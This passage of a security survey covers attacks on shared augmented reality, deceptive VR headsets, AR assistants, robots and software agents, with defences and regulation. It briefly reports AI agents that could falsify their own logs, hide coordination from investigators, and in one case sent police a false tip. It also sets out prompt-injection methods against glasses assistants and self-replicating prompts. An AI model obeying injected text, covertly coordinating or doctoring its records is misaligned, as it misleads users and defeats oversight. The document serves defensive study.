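To show how this could endanger a construction worker, the researchers swapped the coordinates of a grass field and a site with an underground gas line. A sign meant for the field, saying it was safe to dig, then appeared next to the gas line. Mapillary had no public augmented-reality viewer, so the researchers built one from its open-source software. The accepted uploads show a weakness in a real service, but the sign appeared only in the researchers' own viewer.

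They also edited a stop sign into photographs of an empty street, and Mapillary's object detector added it to the map. The sign had to look realistic and appear at the right size in at least three of them. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, now combine map data through the Overture Maps Foundation, so a false entry in one map could reach others.

### Checking where a device is

A depth camera can help distinguish a real room from a picture of one on a monitor, because the monitor is flat. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of colour and depth images from a HoloLens 2 headset, taken in 12 scenes, and tested it on three others. Its precision was 84% and its recall was 80%. These results are promising for so few scenes, but the classifier would make too many mistakes to be the only basis for locking people out. Attackers could also avoid the depth check by using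 a phone without a depth sensor, as long as the service accepts such phones.

A building's owner could put up a printed QR code and change it regularly, so that old photographs stop working. For crowd-sourced maps, Slocum and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users write, giving users a reputation based on past behaviour, or employing moderators who live nearby. All of these cost money or slow the growth of a map that depends on volunteers.

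Robots that share maps can also leak information to one another. In an experiment on real robots, *CILC* (2026) showed that a compromised robot could reconstruct a teammate's approximate path from the place descriptions the teammate broadcast. The proposed remedy is a cryptographic comparison that reveals only whether two descriptions are similar enough to match. This would keep an attacker from collecting the descriptions, but it wouldn't stop someone who has a good photograph of a place, since a description made from the photograph would match.

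Slocum and colleagues reported their attacks to Google and Meta, and their paper describes no fix by either company. Google's documentation for Cloud Anchors, updated in July 2025, still describes matching camera features against a stored map, though the server may run additional checks.

### Who may place, see, move or remove an object

Somebody has to decide who may put which objects where, even if every device reports its position honestly. *Secure Multi-User Content Sharing for Augmented Reality Applications* (Ruth, Kohno and Roesner, 2019) presents ShareAR, a software module for managing these permissions. Its design assumes that users trust the app and the operating system but not each other. The prototype ran on HoloLens headsets, and *New tools to minimize risks in shared, augmented-reality environments* (UW Security & Privacy Lab, 2019) announced that developers could download it.

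ShareAR records who may see and who may edit each object. When Alice shares a document with Bob, his app can ask him to accept it before it appears, which keeps strangers from cluttering his view. If she keeps an object such as a whiteboard private, Bob can still see a "ghost", a plain shape that marks its position without revealing its contents, so he can avoid standing in the middle of it.

A virtual object can have one physical location for everyone, or separate copies for people in different rooms. The app's developer chooses whether deleting an object removes it from one person's view, from the view of everyone who sees it in that location, or from every copy. For an arrow that marks a valve, removing it from only one person's view is the safest option, because a technician who finds the arrow distracting can't remove it for the others.

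Shared augmented reality needs rules for who controls a space as well as who can edit an object. A homeowner may not want guests to leave virtual objects in the bedroom, and few people would want someone to put a virtual "kick me" sign on their back. In Ruth and colleagues' design, objects fade as they approach a protected space. The prototype instead cuts off whatever is within 85 centimetres of the user. The owner of a faded object keeps control of it, so nobody can take over an object by walking up to it. But if the app hides the object from everybody, a malicious user could make other people's objects disappear by standing next to them. A technician working at the valve might accidentally hide the arrow from colleagues in the same way.

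Ruth and colleagues leave open who owns a space, so ShareAR can't resolve a dispute between, for example, a landlord and a tenant over a hallway. The app could show each of them only the objects they approve of, but then they would no longer share a scene. Some conflicts may have no good solution, such as when someone throws a public ball at another person's private wall. If everyone sees the ball bounce, they learn that the wall is there. If the ball flies through, the wall's owner sees something physically impossible. If only the owner sees it bounce, the two people's views no longer match.

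In tests with up to five headsets, ShareAR added less than 5 milliseconds of processing to any operation. Its checks would have stopped some of Slocum and colleagues' read attacks. For example, if only named employees may see the whiteboard, a stranger can't use a photograph of the office to see it. But ShareAR doesn't verify where users are, so it can't protect an object that anyone at the location may see, such as the prize in a city-wide treasure hunt.

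### An arrow on the wrong valve

Suppose a maintenance team has to close valve A in a plant. Two metres to its right is valve B, which looks the same but supplies cooling water to a running machine. The supervisor has placed a virtual arrow at A, but a technician sees it at B and is about to shut off the cooling.

Someone with an account may have changed the arrow's stored position p. Or someone may have uploaded false pictures that shifted this part of the map, so that every virtual object near the valves appears two metres to the right. Or only the technician's headset may have the wrong position. Sound can cause such errors by disturbing a headset's motion sensors, as *Siren Song* (2025) demonstrates. The table shows which checks would reveal each problem.

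| Check | Arrow edited | Map shifted | One headset wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person who moved the arrow have permission? | Only if they don't | No | No |
| Does a colleague's headset show the arrow at the same valve? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the arrow the right distance from other virtual objects? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a printed marker on the wall appear where it should? | No | Yes | Yes |
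| Does the number on the valve match the work order? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A shifted map is hard to detect by comparing virtual objects because they all move together, so their relative positions don't change. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated drones. When an attacker shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount, their relative positions still look right, and only an independent reference reveals the shift. A printed marker on the wall can be that reference if the plant stores the marker's true position where map uploads can't change it.

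The marker doesn't help if someone has edited the arrow, because the map is still correct. ShareAR would block an edit from a visitor but not one made with a supervisor's stolen account. A record of changes would show which account moved the arrow, but perhaps not until the machine had overheated.

If a server calculates the headset's position, software can check for gradual errors. Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*, tested such a method and reported much smaller position errors than without a defence. The method would not detect an arrow edited to appear at the wrong valve, because the headset's position would still be correct.

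Comparing the valve's number with the work order works in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the map. The technician can read the number, or software can read it through the headset's camera. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) presents a system that combines text recognition with a vision-language model to find misleading virtual content. Its dataset has 452 pairs of videos, and each pair shows a scene with and without the added content. But an arrow at valve B would look normal, so such a system would probably miss it unless the system also had the work order.

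People may stop reading valve numbers if the arrow is nearly always right, and they can't be relied on to notice that something is wrong. *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025) studied people working together remotely in mixed reality. Participants were generally worse at recognising attacks that used the virtual surroundings, such as an object blocking their view, than more familiar attacks such as redirected clicks.

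*CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality search-and-rescue exercise built to study how attacks affect teams. The software can show a dangerous virtual object in one place while it does harm in another, which is close to the valve problem. But the user study analysed only delays between an action and its display, so it doesn't show how often a team would act on a misplaced object.

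The plant's operator could do the most to prevent the accident. It could let only its own staff change the map, attach each arrow to an anchor close to its valve, and require technicians to confirm the valve's number before turning it. Checking the number takes a few seconds per valve and would work even if the supervisor had put the arrow in the wrong place by mistake.

### How this compares with connected cars

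Shared augmented reality, like cooperative perception in cars, combines data from many devices into one scene. *When Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Meets Wireless Communications* (2026) warns that exchanging maps and positions gives attackers more points of entry.

An honest device can contradict a false report more easily on the road than in shared augmented reality. If an attacker reports a car that doesn't exist, another car's sensors may show that the space is empty. A virtual arrow is supposed to be in empty space, so a second headset can't disprove it this way. The second headset can help check the map's alignment, but only the supervisor or the work order can establish which valve the arrow should mark.

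The attacks also work on different timescales. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on cars, the attacker had to produce a new forgery about every 100 milliseconds. Cloud Anchors can last for months and street maps for years, so one forgery may mislead many people long after the attacker has gone. But the map's operator also has time to inspect an upload before anyone relies on it, which the software in a moving car doesn't have.

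A technician can also stop and read the valve's number, whereas a car may have to brake before it can confirm a report. A robot doing the technician's job would lack this safeguard if it took the valve's position from the same map and did not have to read the number first. A false picture that now misleads a person could then make the robot turn the wrong valve. In the design that *SHARE* describes, robots and augmented-reality devices already contribute to one map.

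## Headsets and glasses that deceive the wearer

A forged arrow in a shared scene can mislead a technician whose headset is working properly, but an attacker who controls software on the headset can falsify much more. A virtual-reality headset replaces everything the wearer sees and most of what they hear, so the wearer cannot compare the display with the real surroundings. Augmented-reality headsets and smart glasses leave the surroundings visible, but in one experiment most people followed a false virtual signal even when they could see the true one behind it.

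### A copy of the home screen

In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) built an app that imitates the whole interface of a Meta Quest headset. The wearer thinks they have returned to the home screen and opened the browser, but they are still inside the attacker's app. The app can record and change whatever passes between the wearer and a website or another person.

The attack requires developer mode, a setting that lets owners install apps from outside the official store. Yang and colleagues cite reports that millions of users have switched it on. In this mode, a computer on the same Wi-Fi network can ask for permission to control the headset. The wearer can't tell from the request whose computer it is, and many harmless apps and accessories send the same request. If the wearer agrees, the attacker's software finds out which apps and home background the headset uses, then installs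 a matching copy.

When the wearer leaves an app, a script running in the background intercepts the signal that would open the real home screen and opens the copy instead. People expect the scene to change at that moment, so the switch is easy to miss. The script does this every time the wearer leaves an app, which keeps them inside the copy.

In demonstrations, the researchers changed a displayed bank balance to $10 and turned a $1 payment into a $5 payment while the confirmation page still showed $1. The encrypted connection to the bank gave no protection because it ended in the attacker's copy of the browser. In VRChat, a social app, the attacker logged in as the victim on a second headset and relayed the conversation with a delay of about half a second, so each person could hear things the other had never said.

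### Who noticed the copy

Yang and colleagues tested the copied home screen on 27 people aged 20 to 30, without telling them the study was about security. Nine used virtual reality at least weekly, and eight had never used it. Each participant tried some apps, filled in a form in the real browser, and then tried more apps. When they left the last one, the attack moved them into the copy, where they filled in the form again, including their university ID.

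All 27 participants entered the ID. Only one, who used virtual reality every day, voiced suspicion before the researchers explained the attack. Afterwards, 14 recalled differences, such as a different-sized cursor or a missing list of recent apps, but all except the suspicious participant had assumed these were normal glitches. The other 13 had noticed nothing. Some experienced users said these systems glitch and change so often that small differences mean little to them. Others trusted the browser because a well-known company had made it, or repeated what they had done a few minutes earlier.

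This is good evidence that a copied home screen can go unnoticed for a few minutes, but weaker evidence about people using their own headsets. The participants had first seen this headset shortly before, and the form came from researchers they had reason to trust. The suspicious participant said they would probably have looked into it outside a study. The study also didn't include the altered bank pages. A wearer would surely notice a balance of $10, but might suspect the bank before the headset.

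In another study, Yang and colleagues hijacked the headset of an interviewer who questioned 12 people in VRChat. The participants heard the interviewer's live voice for two questions and recordings for the next two. Ten suspected nothing. The two who became suspicious were among the four who spoke to the interviewer every day. One asked for an explanation of a question and got no reply, and the other found a response oddly generic. An interview with fixed questions is among the easiest conversations to fake with recordings. Software that imitates a voice could also answer follow-up questions, but the researchers did not test such software.

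The headset's maker is best placed to stop the attack. Yang and colleagues note that Apple's Vision Pro has no developer mode. Without one, an attacker would have to get the copy into the official store, hidden in an ordinary app with a fake exit button. The wearer could then escape with the controller's home button, which an ordinary app can't intercept. The maker could also have the headset check which program is opening another, or raise an alarm when the real home screen repeatedly opens and closes within moments. Yang and colleagues told Meta about the attack and possible defences, and Meta acknowledged the report.

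### Steering a player across the room

An attacker can also use a headset to make the wearer move. *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick* (Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy, 2019) demonstrates this by slowly shifting the virtual world relative to the real room.

If x is the player's position in the room and s is how far the attacker has shifted the world, the player's position in the game is

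x − s.

If an attacker shifts the virtual world, a player who wants to stay beside a virtual table will walk the same distance in the same direction without meaning to. Casey and colleagues shifted the world by one centimetre per second. To do this, an attacker needs to run a program on the computer connected to the headset. The system kept the room's layout in an unencrypted file that any program could change. The same file held the boundary at which a virtual wall appears to warn players of a real one, and the researchers disabled that warning.

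They recruited 64 people to play one of five games on an HTC Vive, again without mentioning the attack. Each participant played at least one round before the virtual world began to shift, so that the researchers could check that players did not wander to the chosen spot, 1.9 metres ahead, on their own.

| | Did not notice | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the spot | 56 | 1 |
| Did not reach it | 6 | 1 |

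Thirteen players realized where they were only when they bumped into a wall. The result depended heavily on the game. In the four games where players had to reach particular objects or benefited from standing in a certain place, 51 of 54 moved to the target location without noticing. In the fifth, which they could play without doing either, only 5 of 10 did, and the others mostly let the virtual world drift away from them. To work reliably, the attack therefore needs both a shift too slow to notice and a task that gives players a reason to keep their position in the virtual world.

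Casey and colleagues also found that players with and without experience of virtual reality took almost the same time to reach the spot, about three minutes. They treat this as a hint that experience gives no protection. But everybody who reached the spot was following a world that moved at the same speed, so the times would have been similar in any case. (They also misread their statistical test as showing a 92% probability that the groups were alike.)

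The study tested only one speed, so it doesn't show how fast an attacker could shift the virtual world. People who play sitting down are presumably safe from the attack. The maker could prevent this version of it by protecting the file, or by blocking changes to the room's boundary while somebody is playing. Banning all shifts of the virtual world would be harder to justify, because designers can also use them to lead players away from real walls. In *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, Tseng, Bonnail and colleagues (2022) use the term "virtual-physical perceptual manipulations" for techniques that nudge people's movements by altering how they perceive those movements.

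### A false signal in front of a true one

People wearing a mixed-reality headset can often compare virtual content with the real object. Cheng, Tian and colleagues, in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023), tested whether this protects them from deception. Their 21 participants, aged 20 to 28 and mostly in the technology industry, viewed a computer monitor through a camera attached to a Quest 2 headset.

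In one task, participants had to click as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. The headset sometimes added a virtual box, partly transparent and slightly offset so that the real one remained visible. In the table, a click is late if it took much longer than the group's average in an earlier round without virtual boxes.

| Virtual box | Real box when it appeared | Clicked too early | Late among valid clicks |
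|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Red | Red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Green | Green | – | 14 of 21 |
| Red | Green | – | 16 of 21 |
| None, same round | – | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
| None, earlier round | – | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

A virtual box of the right colour slowed participants almost as often as one of the wrong colour, so an attacker can do harm by distracting the wearer without showing anything false. Participants were also slower on levels with no virtual box, apparently because they had become cautious.

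Some of the 15 early clicks may reflect unclear instructions, since nobody had told the participants what to do about virtual boxes. One later said she had wondered whether to follow the green on the screen or the green outside it. But a driver whose headset usually displays helpful information could have the same doubt at a traffic light.

In another task, people had to memorise a sequence of flashing buttons. Twelve failed at level 4 when the headset played sounds, compared with two at that level in the round without sounds. Playing sounds at level 2, which was much easier, had little effect. Seven of the 20 people whose interviews survived had at first thought the sounds were real.

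In the last task, participants counted red playing cards in the headset while the monitor showed an instruction to raise a hand. The instruction grew larger and its background eventually flashed, but 13 of the 21 participants reacted only after the cards had gone. These 13 included 10 of the 16 whom the researchers had told to stay aware of their surroundings.

Fourteen of the 20 interviewees at first blamed glitches, as did the people inside the copied home screen. Some thought the boxes or sounds were there to help them. Two worked out the full purpose of the study, but the attacks still affected them. Knowing that an attack is possible may therefore not be enough to protect users, although some participants got better at ignoring the boxes.

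Cheng and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to people in general. They showed everyone the attacks in the same order and had no round with harmless virtual content, so the results don't separate the effect of malicious content from that of any unexpected content. The participants also sat at a desk and might have been warier in traffic.

### Assistants inside the display

Some headsets and glasses now include an assistant that answers questions about what the camera captures. An attacker can mislead the wearer through the assistant's answers, without drawing anything in the wearer's view. In *Evil Vizier*, Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) attacked four such systems. For three of them, they assumed that an app's developer had included a useful but malicious software library. The library can't stop the app's request to the language model, but it can change what surrounds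 the request. For the fourth, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, the researchers changed only the wearer's surroundings.

| System | What the attacker changed | Examples of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera toolkit for Meta's Quest 3 | The spoken answer | A misleading direction to a door, or an unrelated story |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | The real scene | The wrong calorie count, or an advertisement |
| XR-Objects, Google software for Android | The picture sent to the model | A false price, or a false assurance about allergens |
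| LLMR, Microsoft software run on a HoloLens 2 | The written request | An invisible object that blocks the wearer's input, or code that reveals their location |

The attack on the Quest 3 toolkit depends on timing. The wearer makes a hand gesture and asks a question, and after about a second the camera takes a picture for the model. The library detects the same gesture and sends its own question 1.1 seconds later. The answer to the library's question arrives while the genuine answer is playing and replaces it, so the wearer mistakes it for the reply to their own question.

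XR-Objects sends the model a screenshot that includes virtual objects, not the plain camera image. The library adds text so faint that the wearer may overlook it, and the model follows that text when it fills in the product's price or ingredients. Google could stop the text from reaching the model this way by sending only the camera image, but the model would then have no information about the virtual objects.

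The Ray-Ban glasses were already on sale, and attacking them required no access to the device. A sticker on a packet of biscuits made the assistant name another brand and give the wrong calorie count. Text on a computer screen made it announce a sale at a cosmetics shop. The same weakness lets printed signs misdirect robots, but with glasses the wearer decides whether to act. The wearer can check the answer by reading the packet, though someone who uses the glasses because of poor eyesight may not be able to.

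*Evil Vizier* demonstrates that the attacks are possible, but it reports no success rates and involved no wearers, so it doesn't show how many people would believe a false answer. In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) let people view altered signs and other cues through a Quest 3 in a miniature city. Researchers could use a similar setup to measure wearers' reactions without putting them in traffic.

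An app's maker can also manipulate the wearer, without an outside attacker. Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, studied four dark patterns, designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Hiding information affected people about as much as manipulating their emotions and senses. Checking apps for stolen credentials or malicious libraries would not catch such manipulation, because the app is doing what its maker intended.

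### When the other person wears the glasses

*On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering Attacks* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines the reverse case, in which the wearer is the attacker and tries to win another person's trust. Its system, SEAR, captures that person's face, voice and surroundings through augmented-reality glasses and matches them to a profile compiled from social media. A language model then suggests what the wearer should say, starting with small talk and moving on to shared interests.

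Sixty participants held conversations without help, with the glasses and a language model, and with the full system. Afterwards, 93.3% said they would definitely or probably open a photo link from the person they had met, and 85% would answer a phone call. These figures measure only stated intentions. Bi and colleagues report no matching figures for the unaided conversations, so some of the willingness may come from having had a friendly chat. The participants also took turns as attacker and target, so they presumably knew the conversations were staged and saw little danger in a link.

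The reported rise in trust, from 26.7% to 76.7%, is misleading because the first figure counts only people who gave the top score before the conversation, while the second counts people who gave either of the top two scores afterwards. The clearest result is that people enjoyed the conversations more with the full system, which 76.7% rated "very good", compared with 46.7% for the glasses and model alone.

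The target can't see the suggestions in the glasses, and may not realise that the wearer's mention of a shared interest was based on the target's own social media page. The glasses' maker could make this deception harder by blurring strangers' faces before any app receives the image. None of the products that Bi and colleagues tested did this. Blurring would also disable an app that helps the wearer recognise friends, unless the friends could opt in.

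### Limits on what apps may draw

One general defence is to let the operating system, not each app, decide what may appear on the display. Lebeck and colleagues (2017) proposed such a system, called Arya. Casey and colleagues describe it as a framework for policies on augmented-reality output and recommend it for virtual reality too. For example, a policy might prohibit apps from covering real warning signs. If an app then placed a virtual object in front of such a sign, the operating system would make the object transparent, even if the app's developer had included a malicious library.

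The operating system can enforce this policy only if it can locate the warning signs. If its recognition software finds 95% of them and apps accidentally cover 100 signs, about five will stay hidden. An attacker could keep a larger share hidden by practising on the same headset and covering only the kinds of sign that the software misses. The software could also misidentify a poster as a warning sign and remove the technician's arrow at the valve. An attacker who knew this could put up posters on purpose.

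Many dangers also depend on the situation. A metal spoon is harmless on a table but not in a microwave. *Evil Vizier* tested the Ray-Ban glasses by asking how long to heat the food in a microwave, when the bowl contained a metal spoon and no food. The assistant gave a time. The Quest 3 toolkit, which used the more capable GPT-4o, warned about metal objects. Neither assistant mentioned a mobile phone lying among dishes that needed washing. These scenes are too few to give an error rate, and both models are now old, but the results suggest that software needs to recognise objects and work out what is about to happen to them to enforce a rule about hazards.

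The operating system could enforce some policies without any recognition, such as limiting how much of the view virtual objects may fill or requiring them to be partly transparent. These limits would keep an app from completely blocking the wearer's view, but Cheng and colleagues' virtual boxes were already partly transparent, and 15 of 21 people still clicked on the false green one. The limits also would not stop the attack that moves a player across the room, because that attack does not cover anything.

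For these cases, Cheng and colleagues suggest a reliable way to switch off all virtual content, like the key combination that interrupts a frozen computer. The wearer could also use it to check whether something is real. The copied home screen shows why apps and scripts must not be able to intercept that control. A physical switch wired directly to the display would be safest, although in a fully virtual game the wearer would have to suspect something before using it. Two participants tried to swat the false box away, so Cheng and colleagues also propose that headsets detect this gesture and offer to remove the object.

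Limits on each app may not be enough when several agents share one display. A navigation agent might draw an arrow while a messaging agent plays a sound on the other side, and together they could turn the wearer away from an approaching car even if each stayed within its limits. This is a conjecture, since the experiments on wearers described here each used a single source of manipulated content, and Cheng and colleagues leave settings with several users to future work. Their test software is public, so researchers could start by splitting the cards and the sounds between two agents and checking whether people miss more than with either agent alone.

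## How the three settings differ

The right defence depends on what an agent perceives, what it can do and what happens when it stops. Pausing an email assistant for ten minutes rarely hurts anyone, but a car that stops that long in a motorway lane could cause a crash. The table compares the three settings on the points that affect a defender's choices. Its times are rough estimates, and several of the attacks it lists have happened only in experiments.

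| Case | Way in | Reach of one compromise | Time to respond | Can the harm be undone? | Best evidence | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections between cars | Radio message from an enrolled car | Equipped cars nearby | Seconds at most | Not after a crash | Signed messages, if cars keep them | The receiving car |
| Printed signs | Camera | Any machine that obeys the sign | Seconds | Not after a crash | Camera images | The machine itself |
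| Unitree robots | Bluetooth | Robots in range, and possibly others they meet | Minutes | Software yes, injuries no | Little, if the attacker erases the robot's records | The owner, by cutting the power |
| Robotaxi stoppages | Shared signals, networks or support staff | Much of a city's fleet | Minutes to hours | Traffic yes, a late ambulance no | The company's records | The company |
| Calendar invitations | Text the assistant reads | One user's accounts and devices | Until the user asks about the calendar | Settings yes, leaked data no | The invitation | Google or the user |
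| Self-replicating prompts | Emails, posts and files | Every assistant that obeys a copy | Hours to days | Files yes, leaked data no | Messages and memory files | Each assistant's owner |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Several organisations | Days | Passwords yes, copied data no | Hugging Face's own logs | OpenAI or Hugging Face |
| False objects in shared augmented reality | Pictures and positions sent to the map | Everyone who views that place | Minutes to months | The map yes, a wrongly closed valve perhaps not | The map's upload history | The map's operator |
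| Deceptive headsets | Installed software | Usually one wearer | Seconds to minutes | Some payments yes, a fall no | Often only the wearer's memory | The wearer |

### Ways in and reach

An attacker can fool a face-recognition lock only through its sensors. A museum guide robot also holds conversations, so an attacker can mislead it by talking to it, and a robot with a memory and tools can be attacked in even more ways. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) classify machines by these capabilities and warn that errors in perception carry over into reasoning, plans and actions. A robot maker that adds a chat assistant in a software update should therefore repeat its threat analysis, even if the arm and camera haven't changed.

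In robots and vehicles, one sensor can often check another. A digital assistant that reads that a meeting has been rescheduled has no second sensor to confirm it, so its developer has to limit what the assistant does with unconfirmed information. People wearing virtual reality headsets also can't independently check what they see, so the maker has to protect the way they exit an app, as the attack with a copied home screen showed.

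The reach of an attack also affects how defenders repair the damage. A forged object in a shared map is a single record, so the operator can correct it for everyone at once. If a prompt has copied itself into the memories of 500 assistants, defenders may have to remove it from all 500. If an attacker has blocked a robot's updates, someone may have to fix the robot in person. Makers of assistants and robots therefore need a way to cut off a compromised device, such as cancelling its credentials, before they can clean it.

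### When stopping is safe

Suppose a system receives a warning that is true with probability p. If the warning is true, continuing causes harm H. Stopping causes harm S whether the warning is true or not. If stopping prevents H completely, the system should stop when pH > S, which is the same as

p > S/H.

Suppose an assistant is about to pay a €1,000 invoice that may be fraudulent, and checking it would take €1 worth of the user's time. The assistant should pause to check if the chance of fraud is above 0.1%. Now suppose a car on a motorway receives a report of a pedestrian ahead, and braking hard does a fifth as much harm on average as hitting the pedestrian. The car should brake hard only if the report is more than 20% likely to be true. In an empty car park, braking hard does much less harm because nobody is following, so the car should stop on weaker evidence.

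These numbers are invented, but they show why one threshold can't serve every agent and why slowing down gently makes sense on weaker evidence, though it may not prevent the collision. S also depends on how many machines stop together, as the robotaxi stoppages showed.

A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in four seconds and 55 metres. If a remote worker had to brake for it and took ten seconds to understand the situation, the car would travel nearly 280 metres before it began to slow down. The car must therefore make the first decision itself, and the remote staff can help with what happens next.

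Other machines need their own safe stopping procedures. A drone has to land, and a two-legged robot may fall over if its motors lose power. A robot carrying hot soup should put it down before shutting off.

Pausing a software agent usually causes little disruption, but an agent paused halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies. Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel any passwords it has stored for others to use, which was a problem after the attack on Hugging Face. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 three US agencies advised AI developers to confirm that an incident is contained before agents resume work. The advice is voluntary and covers incidents during training and testing.

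In mixed reality, the safest response to an attack depends on the display. Clear glasses can be switched off and the wearer will still see their surroundings. If a closed headset goes blank, the wearer can't see anything, perhaps in the middle of a step, and this can upset their balance. The maker could instead design the headset to fade out the virtual objects, show a plain camera view and ask the wearer to stand still. If the attacker also controls the camera view, the wearer has to take the headset off.

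The person who first notices the harm often can't stop it, as San Francisco's firefighters found. Operators in every setting therefore need to provide a contact whom outsiders can reach, even during a large incident.

### Undoing harm and keeping evidence

Checks are most useful just before a step that nobody can reverse. A user can restore an altered file from a backup, but can't take back a medical letter that has leaked to a stranger. An email assistant could hold outgoing messages for a minute, and a bank could delay a first payment to a new recipient. A robot that has picked up a knife can still put it down, so it needs the strictest check later, before it moves the blade near a person and risks a cut it can't undo.

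Evidence has to be kept until someone looks for it, which can take more than two months. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives examples. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. In either case, a victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had little left to examine.

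The same executive recommends keeping logs on the system an agent acts on and checking the agent's own account before relying on it. This is sensible because an agent can falsify its own records but has much less control over someone else's. Reading messages between agents may not be enough either. Schroeder de Witt warns that agents could hide coordination in harmless-looking messages, even from an investigator who can read all of them.

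In mixed reality, the most useful evidence would be a recording of what the wearer saw, but it could contain the wearer's bank details and the faces of people nearby. A device maker could instead store only a list of the virtual objects displayed, which app drew each one and when. Investigators could then identify which app drew a false arrow, unless the attacker controlled the software that kept the list.

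### Vehicles

Carmakers work under the most detailed rules. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to show that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life before an approval authority accepts a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer must also assess and reduce the risks to that type. A certificate for the management system lasts at most three years.

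VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a car security vendor, states that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. In Great Britain it has applied to new vehicle types since June 2026. The United States does not apply it, so it did not govern Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

The regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover the vehicle's interactions with external systems. The threats it lists include forged messages from other vehicles, one attacker posing as many vehicles, and an attack that disables a server the vehicles rely on. False detections shared between cars are similar to these threats. A power cut that strands a fleet does not fit well, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A printed sign that misleads a vehicle is also a doubtful case, since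 the camera and the computer may both be working as designed.

The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers can manage these risks. VicOne says companies widely use it to meet the regulation, but the regulation mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what the authorities' assessors should know.

Manufacturers must be able to detect attacks and must keep data that investigators can analyse afterwards. They report to the approval authority at least once a year, or more often if relevant, and the authority can withdraw approval if they don't comply. The regulation requires them to deal with new threats within a "reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days.

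Only a vehicle's manufacturer can obtain approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The manufacturer must therefore pass security requirements on to its suppliers, for example through contracts. This arrangement makes one company responsible for the whole car, but it works less well for cooperative perception, because a manufacturer has no contract with the makers of all the other cars that send reports to its own.

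### Connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a device or network, including headsets, home robots and their apps. Cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules are exempt. The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026.

Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting procedure. A manufacturer files an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's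 cyber security agency, at the same time. The national team passes it on to other countries where the product is available.

The Act requires makers to report a vulnerability only when somebody is using it maliciously. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) specifies "known to be currently exploited by a malicious actor". Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* adds that a previously unknown flaw with no evidence of malicious use doesn't trigger the duty by itself. Researchers testing their own equipment carried out most of the attacks on headsets, robots and assistants in the table, so the makers would not have had to report them under this rule. The reporting platform will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase.

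The reporting duty covers older products too. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that a product sold before December 2027 has to meet the Act's other requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. A robot bought in 2026 could therefore remain in a home for years without meeting them. If it is internet-connected radio equipment, it must still meet the basic security requirements that have applied under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive since August 2025.

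According to Help Net Security, organisations responsible for open-source software do not have to report until 11 December 2027. This matters for agents because many people build them from open-source programs such as OpenClaw.

### Software agents

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties depend on what an AI system is used for. An assistant that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect it from attack. An assistant that only manages a family's calendar is generally not high-risk, even if it can read every email, but its provider must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess serious risks and report incidents.

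The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act that already contained vehicles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products listed there. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machinery makers don't have to meet the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI and in principle don't need a separate assessment under the Act. This spares robot makers some duplicate paperwork, but the security of a robot's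 AI then depends on how well machinery law deals with it.

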